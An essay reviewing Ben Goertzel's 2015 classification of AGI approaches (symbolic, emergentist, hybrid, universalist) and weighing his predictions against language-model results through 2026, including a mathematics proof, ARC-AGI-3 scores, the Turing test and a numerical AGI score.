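The opposing view is that narrow systems can grow into general ones step by step. Goertzel associates it with people who became enthusiastic about AGI after the successes of deep neural networks, and who tend to expect incremental improvement of those networks to lead to AGI. A decent argument for this view is that a system handling more and more kinds of task can save effort by learning what the tasks have in common, which would also help it with new tasks. Breadth and generalization might then be one engineering problem. AlphaZero offers only mild support, because a single method worked for three games but skill in one game didn't carry over to the others. The disagreement is about whether learning enough kinds of task is sufficient for transfer to new ones, or whether transfer needs its own mechanism.

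### Where the four approaches come from

AGI researchers had very different ideas about how to build a general system, which Goertzel sorts into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist approaches. He took the first three categories from *Cognitive Architectures* (Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier, 2008), a short survey from the first AGI conference, whose proceedings he co-edited. He added the fourth, which was probably missing because the survey covered cognitive architectures, or blueprints for the fixed structure of a mind, while universalists start from a mathematical ideal.

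In their earlier book chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel used eight categories: symbolic, symbolic with a focus on uncertainty, neural, evolutionary, artificial life, program search, embedded and integrative. Most fit easily into the later scheme. The two symbolic categories merge, neural networks join evolution and artificial life as emergentist approaches, program search becomes universalist, and integrative becomes hybrid. "Embedded" has no obvious successor, and the chapter's survey of projects omits it. Pennachin and Goertzel predicted that a different scheme would probably seem more natural in ten years, and the 2015 entry does use a different one.

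The shorter list is easier to remember, but it groups together evolutionary programs and neural networks, which have little in common except that nobody writes their finished behaviour by hand.

### Symbolic systems and Soar

Builders of symbolic systems represent knowledge explicitly and write rules for manipulating it. They tend to accept the "physical symbol system hypothesis", which holds that minds exist mainly to manipulate symbols that represent the world or the minds themselves. Soar is a well-known symbolic system, which the AI pioneer Allen Newell used in his attempt at a unified theory of cognition. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar as having a working memory made of symbols, separate long-term memories for procedures, facts and past episodes, and a procedure for making decisions.

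Suppose Soar has to solve a sliding-tile puzzle. Rules that match the current position propose the legal moves, and other rules add preferences among them. If the preferences single out a move, the decision procedure selects it. Otherwise, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to find the best move, for instance by trying the moves internally. It then stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so it can decide immediately the next time a similar position comes up.

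The standard complaint was that symbolic systems used knowledge well but were bad at acquiring it. Rathi cites a 2014 book by Goertzel and two co-authors for the view that such systems tend to be weak in learning, creativity, and episodic and associative memory. Cyc, a huge database of common sense, is an extreme case because its makers employed a large group of trained staff to type in common knowledge. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that even this covered only a small part of the knowledge a mind needs. They considered Soar a "disembodied problem-solving tool" that had moved away from the goal of human-level AGI and was instead used to test theories about limited domains.

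By 2015 this was a little unfair to Soar. Its developers had already added episodic memory, non-symbolic representations and reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its choices according to rewards. Goertzel later counted the newer versions as hybrids.

### Emergentist systems

Emergentists expect every aspect of intelligence, including abstract reasoning, to arise from simpler underlying processes. They usually use neural networks, in which many small units pass signals to one another. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until a given input produces the right output. Nobody writes a rule for recognizing a face, for example, and such a rule would be hard to find inside the trained network. Other emergentists use evolution, randomly altering and recombining programs and keeping the ones that do best, in the hope that meaningful behaviour will appear.

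Rathi's example is DeSTIN, a neural-style pattern recognition system that Itamar Arel, one of the roadmap authors, developed with Robert Coop. Its nodes are arranged in a hierarchy. The lowest nodes process small patches of an image, and the higher ones detect patterns in the output of the lower ones. This is a sensible way to learn to recognize images, but it isn't obvious how adding more levels would enable the system to follow an argument.

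In 2015, Goertzel granted that emergentist systems were "sometimes very strong at recognizing patterns in high-dimensional data", and at reinforcement learning and associative memory. But he objected that nobody had yet shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from a "purely subsymbolic, emergentist approach". The objection predates the article, since Rathi also cites the 2014 book for it. Goertzel didn't say that this was impossible, which made it easier for him to withdraw part of the claim in 2023.

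### Hybrids and OpenCog

Combining symbolic and emergentist systems is an obvious way to try to get both reasoning and learning, if symbolic systems learn badly and emergentist ones don't reason. Some designers connect a large symbolic system to a large neural one. Others build many small agents that each do both kinds of processing.

Pennachin and Goertzel warned against simply combining modules from different schools of AI, because the schools differ in too many ways. They wanted a common way of representing knowledge that every method could work on. In OpenCog this is the Atomspace, which Goertzel and Monroe describe as a weighted, labelled hypergraph, a network in which a link can join any number of nodes rather than only two. The Atomspace holds facts, procedures, goals and memories of events together.

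CogPrime, the AGI design for OpenCog, chooses actions with the scheme "context + procedure → goal". In a certain context, a certain procedure will achieve a goal with some probability. Rathi explains how two components fill in the scheme:

- **Probabilistic logic networks** work out the context by inference. From "cats are mammals" and "mammals have fur", they conclude that cats have fur, and attach a degree of confidence.
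- **MOSES**, an evolutionary program learner, searches for procedures that are likely to achieve the goal.

The search can get stuck because the number of possible procedures grows rapidly with their length. Goertzel expected cognitive synergy to help with this. If MOSES makes no progress, the logic component can use known facts to rule out most of the candidates. In *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, a paper on controlling animated characters and robots, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues proposed this kind of mutual help between types of memory as a foundation for AGI.

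The hybrid approach takes a lot of engineering. Pennachin and Goertzel had found with Novamente, OpenCog's predecessor, that most ideas had to be "reinvented" before they would fit into a shared framework. A hybrid could also combine the weaknesses of its parts instead of their strengths. Goertzel and Monroe admitted that hypergraphs might be a poor way to represent what a robot sees and does, and suggested linking them to deep neural networks. Rathi nevertheless judged CogPrime the most promising route to AGI, mostly because it needs far less computing power than simulating a brain. But Rathi was comparing designs on paper, and the hard part was showing that the synergy between the components actually happens.

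### The universalist approach and AIXI

Universalists define an agent that would be extremely intelligent if it had unrealistic amounts of computing power, then try to scale it down. The approach goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, which gives more weight to shorter programs that reproduce the data so far. Hutter's AIXI extends this from prediction to action.

At step k, with the final step at m, AIXI chooses the action

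a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The last sum runs over every program q that would produce the whole sequence of observations and rewards in response to the actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. In practice, or rather in theory, AIXI does the following:

1. It finds every program that fits everything it has observed so far. Each one is a possible account of its environment.
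2. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. For each available action, it calculates the expected total reward up to step m, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest total, observes what happens, and starts again.

Suppose only two programs fit, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the short program, going left gives a reward of 0.5 and going right gives nothing. Under the long one, left gives nothing and right gives 1. With one step remaining, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for left and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for right, so AIXI goes left. With two steps remaining, the expected total is 1.0 for going left first and 0.8 for going right first. The value of left more than doubles because AIXI learns from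 the first reward, or its absence, which program is correct and can then choose the better direction for the second step.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing an answer. Hutter's reduced version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l and stops each one after time t, but the work per decision grows as t × 2^l. At 100 bits, or about twelve typed characters, there are 2^100 possible programs. Rathi gives the speed of Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer in 2021, as 488 petaflops. If each program took one operation, Fugaku would need about 80,000 years to make one decision.

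Rathi accepts AIXI as a benchmark for what an AGI should be able to do, which is probably its best use. Goertzel and Monroe raised a more basic objection, that AIXI's choices depend on the programming language, as Legg-Hutter scores do. They suspected that much of intelligence is finding a good language for describing the world, in which case the hardest part of the problem is solved before AIXI starts calculating.

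### The entry and the 2014 overview compared

The 48-page overview from 2014 suits researchers, and the much shorter entry suits anyone who wants to know what AGI means, although the AGI Society also lists the overview among its general introductions. The two share a basic structure, and the overview's abstract already lists symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist designs. Goertzel cites the entry for adding the universalist category to Duch's scheme, but he had already added it by the end of 2014.

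The overview and the entry differ most clearly in emphasis. The overview's abstract ends with the difficulty of measuring partial progress, which matters most to people already building AGI systems. In 2023, Goertzel reused the entry's contrast between AGI and narrow AI and its ways of characterizing intelligence, and cited it for the core hypothesis. He seems to have treated it as the compact statement of his position. The overview is still the better source on metrics and the range of designs, which a short article has to compress. The overview's abstract also groups the definitions differently, as mathematical, engineering and biology-inspired, though this may only be a looser summary of the same material.

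Goertzel had more at stake in both texts than most survey authors. Besides chairing the OpenCog Foundation, he was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots, from 2014 to 2019. The division into four approaches makes his own, the hybrid one, look like the natural answer, because symbolic and emergentist systems each lack what the other has and universalist ones need impossible computers. But in 2015 nobody had shown human-level reasoning or language with OpenCog, so the objection to emergentist systems applied to his own project too.

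In Goertzel's defence, he borrowed most of the classification, and the weaknesses he described were common complaints. The core hypothesis reflects his interests more directly. If building general systems is a different kind of work from building narrow ones, AGI needs its own researchers, conferences and funding. Goertzel had spent the previous decade trying to establish all three.

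## How language models tested the 2015 account, 2020 to 2026

In 2015 Goertzel wrote that no one had yet achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing by purely emergentist means. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose without being given a grammar, and it could pick up a new kind of task from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI trained later models further to follow instructions, and by 2023 people were talking to them through ChatGPT.

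In September 2023 Goertzel corrected half of his sentence but did not withdraw the half about abstract reasoning. He wrote that "part of this is not true anymore", because LLMs are reasonably emergentist and do quite well at complex language processing. He added that engineers still design and tune the architecture, so patterns emerge only within it.

He had decent evidence for keeping it. GPT-4 often explained correctly how to solve a type of equation and then got an example wrong. When it multiplied 598,384,893,993 by 9,499,944, its answer started with the right three digits but was about a thousand times too small. Even with plugins, the best systems scored no higher than 36 per cent on SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems.

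Some of the evidence was going out of date as Goertzel wrote. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord reported that GPT-4 could not find an integer n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any non-prime integer works, such as 4, because an if-then statement with a false premise is true. Goertzel noted that by September GPT-4 gave the right answer with the help of a code-running tool.

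### Why Goertzel expected LLMs to fall short

Goertzel classified LLMs as "closed-scope" AI. They may handle a far wider range of tasks than any one person, but their training data determines that range, and he thought they could not generalize to contexts very different from those in the data. People keep inventing tasks that would not have been on the Internet had it existed a century ago. But it is a bit unfair to compare one program with all of humanity over a hundred years, since most individuals never invent a new kind of task either. Goertzel admitted that it wasn't clear how to compare an LLM with one person on the mathematical measures of intelligence.

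He attributed this to the crude way an LLM stores knowledge, as a huge collection of special cases with weights that determine which cases are relevant. He concluded that its output would always be a "judicious recycling" of what it had seen, whatever developers attached to the model. He knew of exceptions, such as a small network trained only on moves in the board game Othello that had developed an internal representation of the board. But he thought that such networks needed a lot of repetitive data to form abstractions, whereas forming them is central to how the brain works.

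Goertzel concluded that improving LLMs step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power, but that LLMs could still be useful parts of such a system. In Hyperon, the new version of OpenCog, an LLM would exchange queries with the Atomspace, and other components would do most of the abstract thinking.

That conclusion is hard to test while people disagree about what counts as AGI. Goertzel also made a more specific prediction. His intuition was that no variation on transformers, the neural-network design behind LLMs, would reach the human level in complex multi-step reasoning, by which he meant roughly the level of PhD research.

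### Research mathematics

On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector and respect addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space with complex numbers, every operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether, similarly, every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the origin alone and the whole space.

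The paper constructs a counterexample, which proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

This is well above the level of an ordinary PhD. If the model is still some kind of transformer, Goertzel's specific prediction was wrong. The result also makes it hard to accept "recycling" as a limit. The proof presumably combines known techniques, but so do most proofs by people, and the result was not in anybody's training data. Goertzel had conceded a similar point about pictures, writing that a lot of human creativity also consists of mixing pieces of earlier work. To keep the objection, he would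 need a way to distinguish recombination from invention that doesn't depend on whether a machine did it.

A model can get through a long argument without being perfect if something reliable rejects its mistakes. His reasoning failed because it left this out. He had argued that nonsense "compounds multiplicatively" through a long argument, and the arithmetic is sound. If each of 100 steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument is right about once in 38,000 attempts. But if a checker catches every wrong step and the model gets three independent attempts at each, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and all 100 succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

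Goertzel had himself described an early case of this, in which GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54 to 84 per cent when it wrote programs to check its answers. He thought such methods were promising for practical applications but not for real work in science. If Anthropic's model found its counterexample without a checker, its individual steps must be far more reliable than GPT-4's, which would be even stronger evidence against his view.

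### Unfamiliar games

Mathematics suits LLMs because so much of it is written down. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is a more direct test of whether their scope is closed. The player gets no instructions in words and has to explore each environment, infer the goal, work out how things behave, and plan. The test closely resembles the video-game scenario that the roadmap group proposed after its 2009 workshop.

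When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, and 100 per cent on an adapted setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

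The adapted setup preserved the September model's reasoning from one request to the next, and this alone raised the model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Goertzel had said that LLMs were weak at memory, and he seems to have been right that this held them back. But a software adapter fixed the problem without requiring a different kind of mind.

A defender of the closed-scope view could say that these games are one family of puzzles, and that developers may have trained their models on similar ones. ARC Prize itself cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But "cannot generalize" is a strong claim, and people designed these games to be unfamiliar.

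In 2011, Goertzel predicted that AGI programs would do very badly on unannounced tasks until they were nearly complete, and would then improve in a jump. The rise in scores from under 1 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September looks like such a jump, but the two figures don't show how scores rose in between. Goertzel was also thinking of designs like OpenCog.

### Are these still the systems he judged?

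The obvious defence of Goertzel is that today's systems are more than the LLMs of 2023, because they call on other programs, keep notes, run code and work towards goals for hours. He now leans towards this view. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira (*Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*), he still held that LLMs in themselves recombine their input "in a shallow way", but he distinguished them from "modern AI", which adds other components. For mathematics and programming, he said, the key is a loop that connects the LLM to a formal verifier or a code interpreter, which supplies the contact with reality that the LLM lacks. He described the 600,000 lines of leaked code behind Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, as "neural-symbolic hackery".

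An LLM with a proof checker does combine emergentist and symbolic parts, and the 2015 entry presented such combinations as a natural way to get both learning and reasoning. But in 2023 Goertzel explicitly included LLMs with tools in his verdict, as long as the LLM coordinated the tools and did most of the work. He excluded only systems with radically new elements, such as a replacement for backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections. A Claude or GPT agent with a code interpreter seems to fall within the class he judged.

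Changes in training offer a better defence. From 2024 developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, rewarding them for answers that a program could check. A model trained this way learns from its own successful attempts as well as from human text, so the Internet no longer determines its scope. "Closed-scope" would then be a fair description of the 2023 models but not of their successors. But this doesn't justify the forecast, because developers built those successors by modifying LLMs. Goertzel also knew in 2023 that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning in making ChatGPT.

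His remaining objections are narrower. He told Shapira that developers train a model, freeze its weights and then use it, whereas a brain keeps learning while it works. If they kept training the model, it would start to lose what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. External memory stores avoid this, but he considers them a commercial shortcut. He also thinks that companies neglect creativity because "you don't need much creativity to make money".

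Goertzel expects human-level AGI around 2029, perhaps as early as 2027 or as late as 2032, with LLMs serving as a "knowledge oracle" for some other central system. In another 2026 piece, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he wrote that it might arrive in 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48. He also wrote there that the returns to scaling had flattened, with ten times the training compute yielding only about twice the improvement on benchmarks. He cited no data for this and was recruiting for his own venture, and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores fits the claim poorly.

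In September 2026 Goertzel told Scientific American's George Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and still lacked a creative spark (Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had arrived with language itself, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that the range of possible tasks becomes open-ended. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objected that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people while reading far less. His criterion is learning efficiency, so a long list of achievements wouldn't satisfy it.

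### The old tests

In 2014 Goertzel thought it might be relatively straightforward to recognize finished human-level AGI, and he gave the Turing test as an example. LLMs have since passed a standard version of that test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were undergraduates and online recruits.

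When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, they picked GPT-4.5 only 36 per cent of the time. The judges also picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so they weren't very demanding.

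Turing predicted in 1950 that the average judge would eventually have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Judges of GPT-4.5 were right 27 per cent of the time. Yet GPT-4.5 could not reliably do a person's job, and the persona made it more convincing without making it more capable. Pennachin and Goertzel had called passing the test sufficient for general intelligence. That now looks wrong, at least for the five-minute version, though the result doesn't cover MIRI's longer and stricter one.

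Robots have done parts of the coffee test. The company Physical Intelligence (2025) showed in *π0.5* that a single learned system could control a robot as it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Later that year, the company's robots made espresso on a professional machine after practising the task. Neither demonstration involved making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the full test requires, among other things. But the tidying results show that a robot's household skills can carry over to new homes, which the arbitrary kitchen was meant to test.

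The academic part of the student test now looks easy, unlike the robot part. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted GPT-4's unedited answers under invented names to five psychology modules at a British university. Markers failed to notice 94 per cent of the submissions, and gave them grades about half a class higher than those of real students. These were take-home exams, and the researchers handled the enrolment. Later models are much stronger. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. An AI can therefore do much of the written work for a degree, but this meets only the academic half of Goertzel's test. The other half matters because exams were supposed to be evidence that a student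 could manage that too.

The employment test is the hardest to score because it covers so many different jobs. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests tasks on an ordinary computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Such tasks make up a substantial part of many office jobs, but a worker who failed at a quarter of routine computer tasks would need constant supervision. Jobs such as plumbing and nursing also need a capable body. Goertzel's own use of Astra, which speeds up his work but hasn't replaced him, is probably typical of a partial pass.

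Recognizing AGI has therefore been less straightforward than he expected. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither specified a test. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, replied that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI credited its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a stronger internal model, and used Astra to formalize and verify the proof.

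### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace such arguments with a numerical score. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on which mental abilities vary together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. They score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total score.

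| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
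| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores date from October 2025, and later models would presumably do better. Each part of an ability has its own marks. General knowledge, for example, consists of five subjects worth 2 per cent each. The definition specifies the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, and people can assess a system by hand with the best tests available. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder to train a model on the answers, though two assessors could reach different totals.

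This is the kind of partial-progress metric that Goertzel doubted anyone could agree on. It puts unfinished systems on one scale and shows what they lack. It also partly avoids his objection that the ranking in any battery of tests depends on the weights. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any reasonable weighting, but its distance from AGI still depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 per cent. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give a total of zero.

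Goertzel could make that last point in terms of cognitive synergy. If a mind works only when its parts work together, 57 per cent of the marks may be far from 57 per cent of a mind. But in his 2011 illustration, a system with only six or seven of its ten components could hardly do anything. GPT-5 scored zero on one ability and less than half marks on four others, and was still useful to very many people. The comparison is loose, because his components were parts of a design and GPT-5's abilities here are categories of test. Even so, LLMs seem to lose much less from a missing ability than he expected.

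He might also object that a collection of narrow programs could score well, and that tests may reveal much less about machines than about people. Hendrycks and colleagues try to address the second objection by testing narrow abilities directly, so that strength in one doesn't mask weakness in another. But full marks in mathematics alongside zero for storing memories would be very unusual in a healthy person, so a machine's score on the tested abilities is weak evidence about untested ones. The definition also leaves out physical skills and specialized job skills, so a system could score 100 per cent and still fail both the coffee test and the employment test.

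Someone with Wang's view of intelligence would say that most of the ten abilities measure what a system can already do rather than how fast it improves. Long-term memory storage comes closest to measuring learning, and both models scored zero on it. That result supports Goertzel's complaint about frozen weights, and it comes from researchers who had no stake in OpenCog. Companies have since given their models external memory that carries over between sessions. The gap is closing quickly if that memory counts as the system's own, but Goertzel would not count it.
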